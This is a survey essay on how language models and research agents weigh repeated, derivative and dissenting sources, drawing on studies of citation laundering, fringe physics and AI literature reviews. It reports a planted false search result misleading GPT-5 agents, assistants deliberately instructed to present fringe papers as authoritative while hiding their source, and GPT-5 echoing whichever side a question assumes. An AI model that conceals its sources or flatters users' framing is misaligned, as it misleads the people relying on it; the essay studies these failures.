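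An assistant that searches an unsettled field will usually find documents on both sides, which makes repetition less persuasive. When Naphade started with one document for each answer, the models changed their answers less often. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of rewordings weakened sooner than the effect of distinct documents, although smaller models still sometimes responded more to rewordings. Naphade therefore recommends that systems deliberately search for dissenting documents. They can do this without knowing where a claim came from, but it only works if someone has published a dissent.

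Naphade also found that step-by-step reasoning changed the models' probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average. But the prompt asked for reasoning only after the model had given an answer, so a model that compares its sources before answering might do better. Users also can't easily find out which document mattered. When asked which of nine documents would change its answer most if removed, Llama-3.1-70B was right on only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

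GroupQA removes web addresses and dates, so it can't show whether a prestigious source would have outweighed the rewordings. Another experiment appears to contradict GroupQA's results. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked small Llama and Gemma models about invented events. Extra copies or rewordings of a document did not significantly improve the answers, but documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post about the same event, improved them by 17% to 47%.

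The two results are compatible because Ross and colleagues used facts that nobody disputed. Their models only had to find the answer, and a differently written document can make it easier to find. In GroupQA and in Schuster's tests, the model already has a rival answer, and repetition helps decide between the two. Varied documents can be useful to an assistant in both situations, but documents written in different styles may still rest on the same evidence, as a press release and a blog post about one experiment do.

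### Dividing the same words differently

The way software divides retrieved text into records affects how much weight models give it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave models 160 words from a single document that supported one answer, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability of that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of their answer by 9 to 32 points. In each comparison, the words and their order stayed the same.

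Part of this effect came from formatting, since four records have four headers and four labels, which make the support look more extensive. When the researchers gave both versions six slots and the same total length, and varied only how many slots held the text, the effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. It kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons, but in four of them it was too small to distinguish from zero.

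In a further test, Liu and colleagues wrote four texts in different genres that all restated one advertising brief for an invented product. Spreading these over four slots instead of one raised support for the product by 27 points in Phi-4-mini but lowered it by 4 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-8B, merging four independent texts lowered their influence by 41 points in one order but raised it by 50 in the reverse order. These models don't weight records by a consistent rule. A developer who chooses how to split papers into blocks therefore also changes, probably unintentionally, how much each paper influences the answer.

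Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Before the model reads anything, software sorts the records by origin and deletes repeated passages within each group. It keeps whatever each record adds and gives each group one place in the prompt. A paper that restates an old result and adds a useful detail can then contribute the detail without counting as a second result.

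Grouping sources by origin requires more information about those origins than a prompt or training does, because someone has to supply the groups. The software will give copies too much weight if it treats them as separate, and separate studies too little if it treats them as copies. The groups can also differ from claim to claim. Two papers may share a dataset for one finding and report new, separate measurements for another, so sorting whole papers into groups once isn't enough.

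### More recent models

Evidence on recent commercial models comes from other kinds of test, which suggest that some models can use information about where a claim came from when they have it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) examined how models judge news reported by several outlets. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 counted the reports and ignored a note saying that they shared a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed such a note, and also distinguished identical reports from differently worded ones. It ignored a false claim that the reports were independent, which is a useful defence against people who try to pass off copies as confirmation.

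But Gemini overcorrected when given the note. It gave less weight to the group of reports than to a single report, even though copies shouldn't change the odds.

This kind of overcorrection makes instructions hard to judge. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) told models to count each source only once, using problems with exact correct answers. Each report was right 65% of the time. If a claim starts at even odds, three independent reports should raise its probability to 86%, while three copies of one report should raise it only to 65%. Shao and colleagues found that the value of the instruction depends on how the model behaves without it. A model that would have estimated 80% for the three copies can improve, but one that would have estimated 60% is already too cautious, and more caution makes it less accurate. In their tests, following the rule did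 not necessarily make a model more accurate.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that most models do not treat repeated messages as the sum of single ones, which suggests some sensitivity to shared sources. However, it finds that models adopt an outside error more often when it matches an answer they already found plausible. A claim that is common in training texts is likely to be plausible to the model before it searches. If the search then returns more copies of the claim, the same repetition could influence the answer twice.

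The clearest evidence that newer models don't just follow the majority comes from Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated some quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the critical cases, one source disagreed with the rest. The researchers scored the model's own estimate by how far it moved towards the dissenter:

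score = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the others)

A score of 0 means the model sided with the others, and 1 means it fully adopted the dissenter's figure. A dissenter who stated only a number had almost no influence. When the dissenter described a plausible method and gave statistics, the score rose to 0.68 for Opus 4.5, 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

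This is what we would want from an assistant, since one careful measurement can be worth more than several bare assertions. But the models hardly checked whether the measurement made sense. In some versions, the dissenter claimed that data from 2,400 customers put the true figure between 74.97% and 75.03%. A sample that size would give a range of roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. When the models reviewed this claim by itself, they nearly always identified the flaw. Yet across all the topics, dissenters with impossible statistics scored 0.67 with Opus 4.5 and 0.48 with GPT-5.4.

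Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for. They describe the result as blanket scepticism, because trust in sound statistics fell too. In their figures, though, the checklist helped some models distinguish impossible statistics from sound ones somewhat. With it, Opus 4.5 scored 0.28 for impossible statistics and 0.50 for sound ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.26 and 0.54. This was possible only because the researchers knew the flaws in advance, and an assistant reading an unfamiliar paper has no such list.

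Current models also differ in how far they defer to authority. In Kumar and Chopra's test, the word "verified" overturned most of Grok-4.20's correct answers but barely affected Gemini-3.1-Pro.

### When the agent stops at the first result

A deep research agent chooses what to read, so a claim that is common on the web may never reach its prompt. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. Several independent articles supported each true claim. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. There was no limit on how much the agent could search or read.

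That one article reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%, even though the correct information appeared more often than the false information. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page requests per question with the false article present and 6.5 without it, so the contradiction between sources did not prompt it to look further. People using the same search tool got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it, though this was a small sample from one of the four webs.

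Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models rely too much on whatever ranks first, but they did not try the false article in other positions. The agents may also have chosen the false article because using one page was easier than combining several. The researchers wrote it specifically for the topic of the question and filled it with precise figures and invented studies, while no single true article contained the whole answer. Either way, the experiment shows that repetition affects an agent only through the pages it reads. If the nine supporting papers in the twelve-document case filled the first page of results and the failed replications were on the second, the agent might never discover the dispute.

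### Software that counts supporters

Some systems favour frequency by design. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, describe a filter that protects a model from false passages in its search results. It treats each retrieved sentence as a claim and uses a small language model to decide which claims support or contradict each other. It then gives each claim a score:

score = log(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × search score

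Here n is the number of claims from other passages that support this one. Trust depends on the type of website and ranges from 0.20 for a forum to 0.90 for Wikipedia; government and university sites get 0.80. The search score runs from 0 to 1.

A claim's first supporter adds 0.69 to its score, the second adds 0.41, and the third adds 0.29. Moving the claim from a forum to Wikipedia, which covers the whole range of trust, adds only 0.35, less than either of the first two supporters adds. Eletter and colleagues chose these weights so that no prestigious site could override broad agreement. They reason that correct claims tend to recur across different sources, while false ones tend to contradict each other.

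That was true in their tests, where the filter raised GPT-4o-mini's factual accuracy score from 54 to 83 when half of the passages were false. But the researchers created the false passages by having a model corrupt real ones one at a time, so the errors were unlikely to match. In a scientific dispute, a mistaken claim can recur as consistently as a correct one, because many papers build on the same result. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may treat false information as trustworthy when it is repeated across sources.

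Suppose the filter correctly recognises which documents agree in the twelve-document case. Each of the nine papers that rely on the early result has eight supporters, so it scores at least 2.20 before trust or search rank is counted. Each failed replication has at most two supporters, the other replication and the specialist's critique. Even with both, the highest trust and the best search score, it reaches only 1.85.

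The filter next looks for a set of claims with high scores, many links of support and few contradictions. Each replication contradicts nine papers and agrees with at most two documents, so removing it improves the total unless the filter scores the contradictions as very weak. The filter would remove the critique for the same reason. MIRAGE does search for extra evidence against its leading claims, but any resulting penalty would have to outweigh eight links of support. The model that writes the answer would then probably receive nine papers in agreement and no sign of a dispute. Requiring the surviving claims to come from at least two websites wouldn't help, since papers on one result can easily appear on two publishers' sites.

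Other designs lean towards authority. *RAVE* (Li and Zubiaga, 2025) ranks search results by relevance, weighted 0.6, and the credibility of the website, weighted 0.4. It does not count how many sources support a claim. The system has the more modest purpose of deciding whether a claim can be checked. Applied to the twelve documents, its formula wouldn't reward the nine papers for their number. But like MIRAGE's, it doesn't account for where a claim originated.

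### Finding out where a claim came from

*LaunderBench* (2026) calls the underlying problem citation laundering, where several citations appear to confirm a claim but all go back to one weak origin. Expert fact-checkers deal with this by leaving the page and tracing the claim to its source, but tests of AI citations usually check only whether the cited page supports the sentence. An assistant could get a perfect score on such a test while citing nine papers for a result that one team obtained once.

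Comparing the wording of documents does not reliably reveal their origins. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover them from text alone, because the same words can have different histories. Two laboratories might report a value of 4.2 in the same sentence because each measured it, or because one measured it and the other copied it. In practice, rewording defeats simple tools. Two standard methods for detecting duplicates missed every group of texts that restated the same advertising brief in a new genre. Comparing the texts by meaning did find the groups, but the researchers had written them to a regular pattern. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a detector based on text similarity never recognised an article that a language model had rewritten.

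For news, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* suggests more promising clues: agency credits, outlet ownership, publication times, and errors or quotations that several articles share. Scientific papers have some equivalents, such as citations, dataset names and a misprinted number repeated across a dozen papers. An assistant could collect these and give the model a table of origins instead of telling it to be careful. Such a table worked better for Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, though neither approach worked for Phi-4.

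Records of origin also have limits. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that people who want to appear independent can hide or falsify where their claims came from. It also notes that even a complete and honest record, which can show that one document derives from another, can't rule out an unrecorded common cause. In the twelve-document case, for instance, both failed replications might have used the same insensitive instrument.

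## What specialists know that the literature does not say

Specialists rely on knowing which papers their colleagues have stopped taking seriously, and even a perfect record of where every claim came from would leave this out. It is part of a field's tacit knowledge, which specialists pick up from practice and conversation and have not written down. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *What does it mean to understand how a scientific literature is put together?*, gives other examples, such as which results would change researchers' minds. According to the post, outright refutations of abandoned papers are hard to find. An assistant that finds no rebuttal may therefore rate a paper more highly than any specialist does.

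### A paper that ten physicists ignored

Since 1972 the sociologist Harry Collins has studied physicists who look for gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that Einstein's theory predicts. In late 2010 a physicist whom Collins calls John Clapham sent him a published paper arguing that LIGO, a billion-dollar programme and the main American detector, could never find them. LIGO sends laser light down long tubes and compares the beams when they return. Clapham argued that the waves' effect would appear only if the light passed through an insulating material, but the tubes contain a vacuum.

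Clapham worked in the physics department of an established university, and a physicist in the field told Collins that Clapham's paper looked professional. In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins describes emailing it to twelve gravitational-wave physicists and asking what they would normally do with such a paper. Ten replied, most of them very senior. None had seen it before, and none planned to study it further. Two knew the journal, and one had heard of Clapham.

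Several of the ten physicists mentioned conflicts with well-known experiments, but only one said he could reject the paper on purely technical grounds, because his own earlier calculations disagreed with it. Collins did not take a side on the physics. In 2015, LIGO detected gravitational waves with a vacuum in its tubes, which showed that the physicists had judged the paper correctly, mostly without checking its argument.

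### Eight reasons to stop reading

Collins combined the replies with his own knowledge of the field into a list of eight reasons. Software could check some of them in bibliographic records, the databases that list papers, authors and citations:

| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could software check it in bibliographic records? |
|---|---|
| Training directs specialists' attention elsewhere | No |
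| The style seems wrong, in ways that are hard to state | No |
| Never heard of the journal | Yes, by seeing whether specialists cite it |
| Never heard of the author | Yes, in the same way |
| Never came across this paper or similar ones by the author | Mostly |
| The author has little record of scientific accomplishment | Partly, since someone has to set the standard |
| The journal and paper keep citing the same few people | Yes, but there is no agreed limit |
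| It is a typical attack on relativity, a debate that specialists left long ago | No |

Collins's own account is more pessimistic than this table. After nearly forty years among these physicists, he could use only the last reason himself. He had never heard of the journal or the author either, but he could conclude nothing from this because he didn't know which ones he should have heard of. Software has an advantage here because it can list every journal that LIGO's scientists cite and find that Clapham's is missing.

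The assistant would also find that Clapham had posted more than 50 papers on arXiv, the server where physicists share work before peer review, and that the latest 40 were all under "general physics". Moderators use this category when they think an author is qualified but no group of specialists wants to read the paper. The site doesn't explain this, but physicists do on blogs and forums, where the assistant could find it.

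Citation patterns are harder to interpret. Four of the physicists noticed that Clapham mostly cited himself and a few obscure journals, but one pointed out that Collins's own paper had a similar rate of self-citation. A physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious warning signs.

The last reason is the hardest for an assistant to detect, because the evidence for it is that specialists have stopped writing about a claim. Collins says that a claim has passed its "sell-by date" when specialists have given it a fair hearing and moved on, even if nobody has conclusively refuted it. Its defenders keep publishing, so the dispute still looks active to outsiders. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, urged members of parliament to read the large online literature on the dangers of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies. By then,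 mainstream specialists hardly disagreed about giving it to pregnant women for short periods.

### Where new science gets sorted

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) base an argument about language models on this list. New ideas enter science in large numbers, and most are useless. Specialists sort them largely by talking in small groups whose members trust each other. Journal papers and textbooks come later, as agreement grows. Models learn from these written sources, so on this view their answers are most reliable where consensus is old and least reliable in unsettled fields, where knowledge is newest.

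Their example of unwritten know-how is an early type of gas laser, the TEA laser. Scientists who built one from circuit diagrams naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench. The long lead from there to the electrode had too much inductance, which slows changes in current, and the laser failed. People who knew a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor, upside down just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. They could succeed without understanding why this mattered, and the explanation spread only later.

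The laser example complicates the case of the twelve documents, where two independent teams failed to replicate an early result. Their independence makes the failures more informative, but a team that has never talked to the original laboratory may also lack a trick that nobody wrote down. Specialists may know whether these teams lacked one, but that information probably isn't in the papers.

Marginal Revolution proposes recording leading researchers as they explain how their field works and giving the transcripts to language models. Collins and Thorne are more doubtful. They think a model placed among gravitational-wave physicists would still lack the broad apprenticeship in physics that those specialists completed first. They also worry that nobody would control whose talk the models learned from. The proposal still seems worth trying, because Collins got useful reasons from ten physicists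 with one email. But specialists, like language models, may give reasons that did not drive their choices.

### Can written traces replace conversation?

Software can detect some of the "tacit aspects of style" on Collins's list, though from a paper's text and not from bibliographic records. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) describes two programs that screen submissions to arXiv. One compares a paper's technical vocabulary with that of each field. The other uses only the most common words, such as "and" or "that", which people trained in physics use in characteristic proportions. Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, built the vocabulary program to sort papers by subject and found by accident that the papers it couldn't place were often fringe work.

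*A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) reports that moderators rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions in one year, and that the software had flagged 88% of the rejected papers it could process. This figure may overstate the software's performance, because moderators see the subject program's results before they decide, and the program learns partly from their decisions. It also doesn't measure how many good papers the software flagged.

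The researchers then tried papers that specialists disregard for reasons that don't appear in the papers themselves. The software would have flagged Clapham's paper, but it passed a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, the founder of gravitational-wave detection. Most specialists had stopped believing Weber's detections by about 1975. The 1996 paper's claims would have deserved a Nobel prize if true, yet Collins could find nobody in the field who had read it.

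The software also found nothing fringe in a 1989 paper reporting that Weber's detector and an Italian one had picked up signals from an exploding star. According to the paper, producing the waves would have required converting 2,400 suns entirely into radiation. The software can't detect that problem by counting words, but a current model that reads the paper might.

Citation counts did not separate these papers from respected ones. The 1989 paper had 67 citations by August 2015, at least one from critics who wanted to discredit it. Weber's 1996 paper had eight, including three by Collins and one by Weber's wife. An assistant that followed Collins's citations would learn that physicists had ignored the paper, but only because a sociologist happened to be studying this field.

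Reviews, blogs and published referee reports can also convey what specialists know, though unevenly. Reyes-Galindo once cited a 1978 acoustics paper that had dozens of citations and seemed credible even to a senior co-author. An anonymous referee warned that citing it might revive a "silly polemic" from the 1970s. Such remarks usually stay private. Written sources therefore seem to be enough to identify crude fringe papers and famous failures, but often not a competent paper that a field has quietly dropped.

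### GPT-5.1 with a fringe library

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tested what happens when an assistant's library consists of fringe papers. They used OpenAI's tool for customising ChatGPT to build two assistants on GPT-5.1, without retraining the model. They gave each assistant ten papers from viXra, a server for alternative theories. One set was about gravitational waves, and the other was about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that physicists can measure but can't derive from theory. The researchers instructed both assistants to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to reveal their source.

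Two physicists wrote the questions and marked the full answers from 0 to 10 for correctness. These are both physicists' scores for ten of the eleven questions:

| Question | Unmodified GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 with fringe papers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law explain the fine-structure constant? | 6, 10 | 1, 1 |
| Can a closed mathematical expression represent it? | 7, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Can the Madelung constant, a number from crystal physics, express it? | 7, 8 | 0, 0 |
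| Can it be derived from optimal packing? | 7, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7, 9 | 1, 0 |
| What are they? | 7, 9 | 0.5, 2 |
| Can anyone detect them? | 8, 9 | 1, 2 |
| Has anyone detected them? | 7, 6 | 2, 1 |
| Has LIGO detected them? | 8, 7 | 2, 2 |
| Are there other ways to detect them? | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |

The average falls from 7.8 to 0.9. The physicists had also chosen the fringe papers, so they could probably tell which assistant wrote which answer, but that cannot explain such a large gap. The team's non-physicists said they could not have spotted the wrong answers without help. When the team repeated the exercise, the answers were worded differently but meant much the same, so a user who asked again as a check would have been falsely reassured.

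This result mainly shows that the customised versions of GPT-5.1 followed their instructions, since the unmodified model gave mostly correct answers to the same questions. The comparison doesn't include an assistant that had the papers but neutral instructions, so it can't show how GPT-5.1 would treat those papers if a search returned them. Shah and Ozgur's experiment, in which a single false article at the top of the search results misled GPT-5, is better evidence of poor judgement. Collins and colleagues' work does show, as they say, that someone could easily build a misleading assistant.

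The assistant's claim that the literature consistently derives the fine-structure constant from deeper laws does suggest poor judgement. It listed ten derivations based on ideas as different as knots, chaos theory and the packing of spheres. In its answers, one author predicts about 136.85 for the inverse of the constant and another gets 137.036. A reader can see that these can't both be right without knowing any physicists. The assistant could have followed its instruction to trust the papers without presenting them as agreeing.

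The team also asked a panel of ordinary models to write up an invented discovery for a physics journal, in which LIGO had seen a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models objected that neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the signal from such a heavy system would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. Noticing the frequency problem may take some familiarity with the instrument, but the limit on neutron star mass is widely published, so a lack of access to specialists' conversations can't explain why most models missed it. They may not have checked the claim because they were only asked to write the paper.

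### New problems with checkable answers

Collins and Thorne also make a much broader claim, that language models are "not going to exceed human understanding". They think models often seem to get cleverer because people have written down more solutions for them to learn from, and that models fail when a question is truly new.

Collins and Thorne's evidence is a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one containing a car and two containing goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining box. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. Their version is set after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025 they gave it to 20 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 20 advised switching, and none considered the goat's value. All ten people whose answers were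 included did consider it, but the researchers had excluded four others, two for giving no explanation and two for disputing the standard solution.

The theory behind this test is hard to refute. Under it, models that fail lack understanding, and if they later succeed, someone must have discussed the puzzle online or corrected the models by hand. But ChatGPT correctly handled a version that Collins had made up, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. This result fits the theory badly, and Collins and Thorne concede that how ChatGPT did it "remains a puzzle".

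Open problems in mathematics make a better test, because no one has written down the solution and a computer can check a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard tasks. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Models can therefore answer some questions that nobody had answered before.

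Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, so Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics is close to what they call a "hypernormal" science, where everyone agrees on the procedures and machines can help solve the remaining puzzles. But they say hypernormal work needs time and resources rather than creativity, which is a poor description of finding a construction that specialists had failed to find for years.

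They could also say that a proof is not the same as understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems but call this only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. That defence saves the broad claim by making it imply little about which problems models can solve.

The narrower argument about tacit knowledge is stronger. A computer can check a proof regardless of its author's reputation, but no comparable program can determine whether a replication failed because the researchers didn't know an unwritten trick, or why specialists stopped trusting a detector.

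### When the minority is right

One of the physicists who dismissed Clapham's paper volunteered that he knew the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Physics has come close to making that mistake before. For long periods physicists did not consider the foundations of quantum theory a respectable subject. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016) say in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* that journals wrongly dismissed work by David Bohm and others. Several leading British universities now have large groups in the field.

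A filter that judged these physicists by their associates would have flagged them. The Fundamental Fysiks Group, formed at Berkeley in 1975, applied quantum physics to telepathy. One member was John Clauser, who later shared the 2022 Nobel prize with Aspect and Zeilinger. The historian David Kaiser told the magazine Nautilus that unfashionable work from this period became essential to quantum computing and encryption. He doubted that arXiv would have accepted some of the more colourful ideas.

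These examples can't show how often a dismissed minority is right, because people remember only the successes. A database of dissident science listed 2,290 people in 2014, many of them with their own theory to replace relativity or the Big Bang. Since the theories contradict each other, most must be wrong. An assistant that gave every dissenter equal space would mislead its readers far more often than it would point them to someone like Bohm.

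Current cases are harder to judge. Two students of the Geneva physicist Nicolas Gisin argued in a paper that it is impossible to fall into a black hole, and arXiv rejected it. Gisin found their calculations clear, Ginsparg saw elementary errors, and a peer-reviewed journal published the paper. Authors who cross between fields are especially likely to face such disputes, because the software flags unusual combinations of vocabulary. Reyes-Galindo describes how a researcher at a well-regarded institution submitted a paper with atypical mathematics that ended up in general physics. A scientist who knew the techniques did not think the author was a crank, but said that one of the diagrams would make physicists think so.

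In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017) suggest judging groups by how they do science rather than by whether their claims seem rational. A group deserves less attention if it exists mainly to oppose the mainstream, or if it prizes individual brilliance and rejects collective judgement altogether. By these criteria the foundations of quantum theory count as mainstream science, even though arXiv has turned away many people who work on them. An assistant could apply the criteria to mission statements and editorials. Clapham's journal, for example, published a declaration accusing mainstream editors of censorship. But the criteria describe organisations, so they help little in judging a lone specialist, such as the one who wrote the critique among the twelve documents.

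The physicists' eight reasons are also mostly reasons not to spend time on a paper, rather than evidence that it is wrong. One of them had a folder of about 800 downloaded papers he had not yet read. Another said that finding out whether Clapham had a real insight would take an enormous effort. An assistant can read far more than they can, so it has less need to dismiss a paper unread. It can report that specialists disregard a claim and separately check the argument as far as it is able. With Clapham's paper, it could have followed up the physicists' remark that the claimed effects would have shown up in many other experiments.

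## How AI literature reviews compare with specialists' judgement

Specialists who disagree about a question can still grade a literature review of it by checking whether it mentions the important experiments, presents the rival views fairly and cites suitable papers. Several research groups have compared AI systems with specialists in this way, but only a few used questions that specialists still dispute.

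### A panel on superconductivity

The most detailed test is a study of copper-based superconductors by Guo and colleagues, including physicists from Cornell and researchers at Google. They had twelve specialists write the 67 questions. One question, which has a numerical answer, asks at what level of doping (roughly, how many charge carriers chemists add) a certain change occurs in a compound called LSCO. Another, on which physicists disagree, asks what evidence supports a "quantum critical point", a phase transition at absolute zero that some physicists think explains these materials' odd behaviour.

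The panel also recommended 15 review articles. The researchers gathered the papers that these articles cite, added 28 recent ones, and had a language model pick out the experimental studies. This left a library of 1,726 papers. Two of the six systems answered only from this library: Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about uploaded documents, and a custom system built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 searched the web.

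The researchers collected all the answers in December 2024 and hid the systems' names from the graders. Nine specialists each graded some of the answers as bad (0), OK (1) or good (2) on four criteria:

- balance, meaning that the answer presents several views where the field disagrees
- comprehensiveness, meaning that it leaves out no known experimental facts
- succinctness
- evidence, meaning that it rests on trustworthy experiments and cites them properly

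Two specialists also graded the images from Perplexity and the custom system, the only two systems that regularly supplied any. They rated the custom system's images higher.

NotebookLM had a statistically significant lead over every other system on balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. In Google's own account, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, Venugopalan and Kim (2026) rank the custom system second overall and conclude that the two systems with curated sources outperformed those that relied on the open web.

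The paper's significance tests support a narrower conclusion. On comprehensiveness, the custom system did not differ significantly from any of the four web systems. On balance, it beat Perplexity and Claude, but not ChatGPT or Gemini. On evidence, it seems to have beaten only Claude. The tests don't show which system scored higher, but NotebookLM's lead on evidence was far clearer over the custom system than over ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini, which is hard to explain unless the custom system scored below all three. Guo and colleagues blame the custom system's simple text search. Curated sources weren't enough, since NotebookLM and the custom system used the same library but got very different grades.

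NotebookLM had other advantages. The researchers told it to summarise the "major different perspectives", which is nearly the definition of the balance criterion, whereas the web systems apparently received only the questions. Publishers' paywalls covered 961 of the 1,726 papers, so the web systems could freely read fewer than half of them. Google makes NotebookLM and employs some of the study's authors, although the blind grading limits how much this could have affected the grades.

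NotebookLM's biggest advantage was that people had already chosen its sources. Twelve specialists picked the review articles, and the researchers who wrote those articles had picked most of the papers. NotebookLM never had to decide whether a paper belonged in the library, which is the first thing an assistant has to do for an ordinary user. The customised GPT-5.1 assistants that repeated fringe physics also had their sources chosen for them, but those sources were bad. NotebookLM's lead does show that a capable system can write a more balanced answer when specialists supply the papers and someone asks for the competing views.

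Even then, NotebookLM made mistakes in weighing the papers. When asked how electrons pair in these superconductors, it cited early evidence for one kind of pairing in some of the compounds, although later papers in its library had overturned that view. It also credited a finding to neutron scattering, a method that can't measure pairing symmetry. On the quantum critical point, the panel expected ten lines of evidence, and the best answers gave only a few. The systems missed relevant papers that never used the phrase "quantum critical point".

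The specialists were still surprised by how competent the systems were, and found all six satisfactory on the LSCO question. While the paper was being written, some of them noticed that newer models produced better text, but they did not repeat the grading. The results therefore describe systems that are now two years old.

### Reading lists that hardly overlap

Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, tested the step that the curated library skipped. They used eight new research projects. For each one, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic wrote a short description and listed up to 50 of the most important papers. Other students gave the description to three assistants in mid-2025, with the same limit of 50. The physicists then marked which of the assistants' references were irrelevant:

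| | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| References listed | 219 | 157 | 325 |
| Also on the physicists' lists | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Relevant, but not on the physicists' lists | 118 | 119 | 157 |
| Irrelevant | 84 | 20 | 157 |

The physicists listed 194 papers in total. The researchers report an overlap of less than 6%, which is the number of shared papers divided by the number on either list. For Deep Research, that is 18 out of 333, or 5.4%. Those 18 papers are 9% of the physicists' papers. The true overlap is probably somewhat higher, because everyone sorted their papers into four categories, such as "review" and "recent", and a paper counted as shared only if both sides put it in the same category.

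Low overlap doesn't by itself mean poor judgement. The physicists accepted 87% of Deep Research's references as relevant, compared with 62% for ChatGPT-4o and 52% for Gemini. They had listed only 24 papers per project on average, so the limit of 50 can't explain why they left out most of the references they later accepted. They may not have known about those papers, or may have considered them relevant but unimportant. The 6% overlap is also hard to interpret because the study didn't include a second physicist's list for the same project. Two specialists working separately might not list many of the same papers either.

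Deep Research left out 176 of the 194 papers that the physicists running the projects considered most important. Judging by the titles, the assistants followed the keywords in the project descriptions, while the physicists also chose foundational papers and work from neighbouring areas of research. In a project on whether a certain kind of field could have driven the early expansion of the universe, the physicist's list leaned towards basic field theory, and the assistants stayed close to cosmology. The systems in the superconductivity study also missed papers that didn't use the question's wording.

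Hell and colleagues repeated that project in July 2026 with ChatGPT Pro 5.5. Among the mid-2025 references that the physicists had not listed, 3% did not exist and 64% had at least one wrong detail, such as the first author. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 made no such errors, but it found four of the 14 papers on the physicist's list, the same number as ChatGPT-4o. One project is very little evidence, but it suggests that an assistant can become much more accurate about references without choosing them more like a specialist.

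### One-sided reports

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, examined finished reports. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to nine AI search and research tools. Of these questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies. The researchers called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. They called it overconfident if it was one-sided and GPT-5 gave its tone the highest of five confidence ratings. For each relevant statement, GPT-5 also judged whether any source listed in the report supported it.

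| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

An answer needed only one opposing sentence to pass the test for balance. GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements, yet more than half of its answers to the debate questions failed. Copilot had the most one-sided answers but no overconfident ones, so a report can sound cautious and still cover only one side. The figures for unsupported statements are less certain, because GPT-5's judgements correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

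The wording of the questions probably explains part of the one-sidedness. Questions such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" take one side for granted. GPT-5 argued for whichever side the question assumed, even when the researchers asked about the same debate from both sides. This is a serious fault in a research assistant, because people often ask such questions, but it may come from going along with the user rather than from misjudging the literature.

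The measure also doesn't assess how well a report weighs opposing views, so a report that mentions the other side in one dismissive sentence passes. On a settled question, a one-sided answer may be right, and public controversies often combine settled facts with disagreements about values.

### Generous grades

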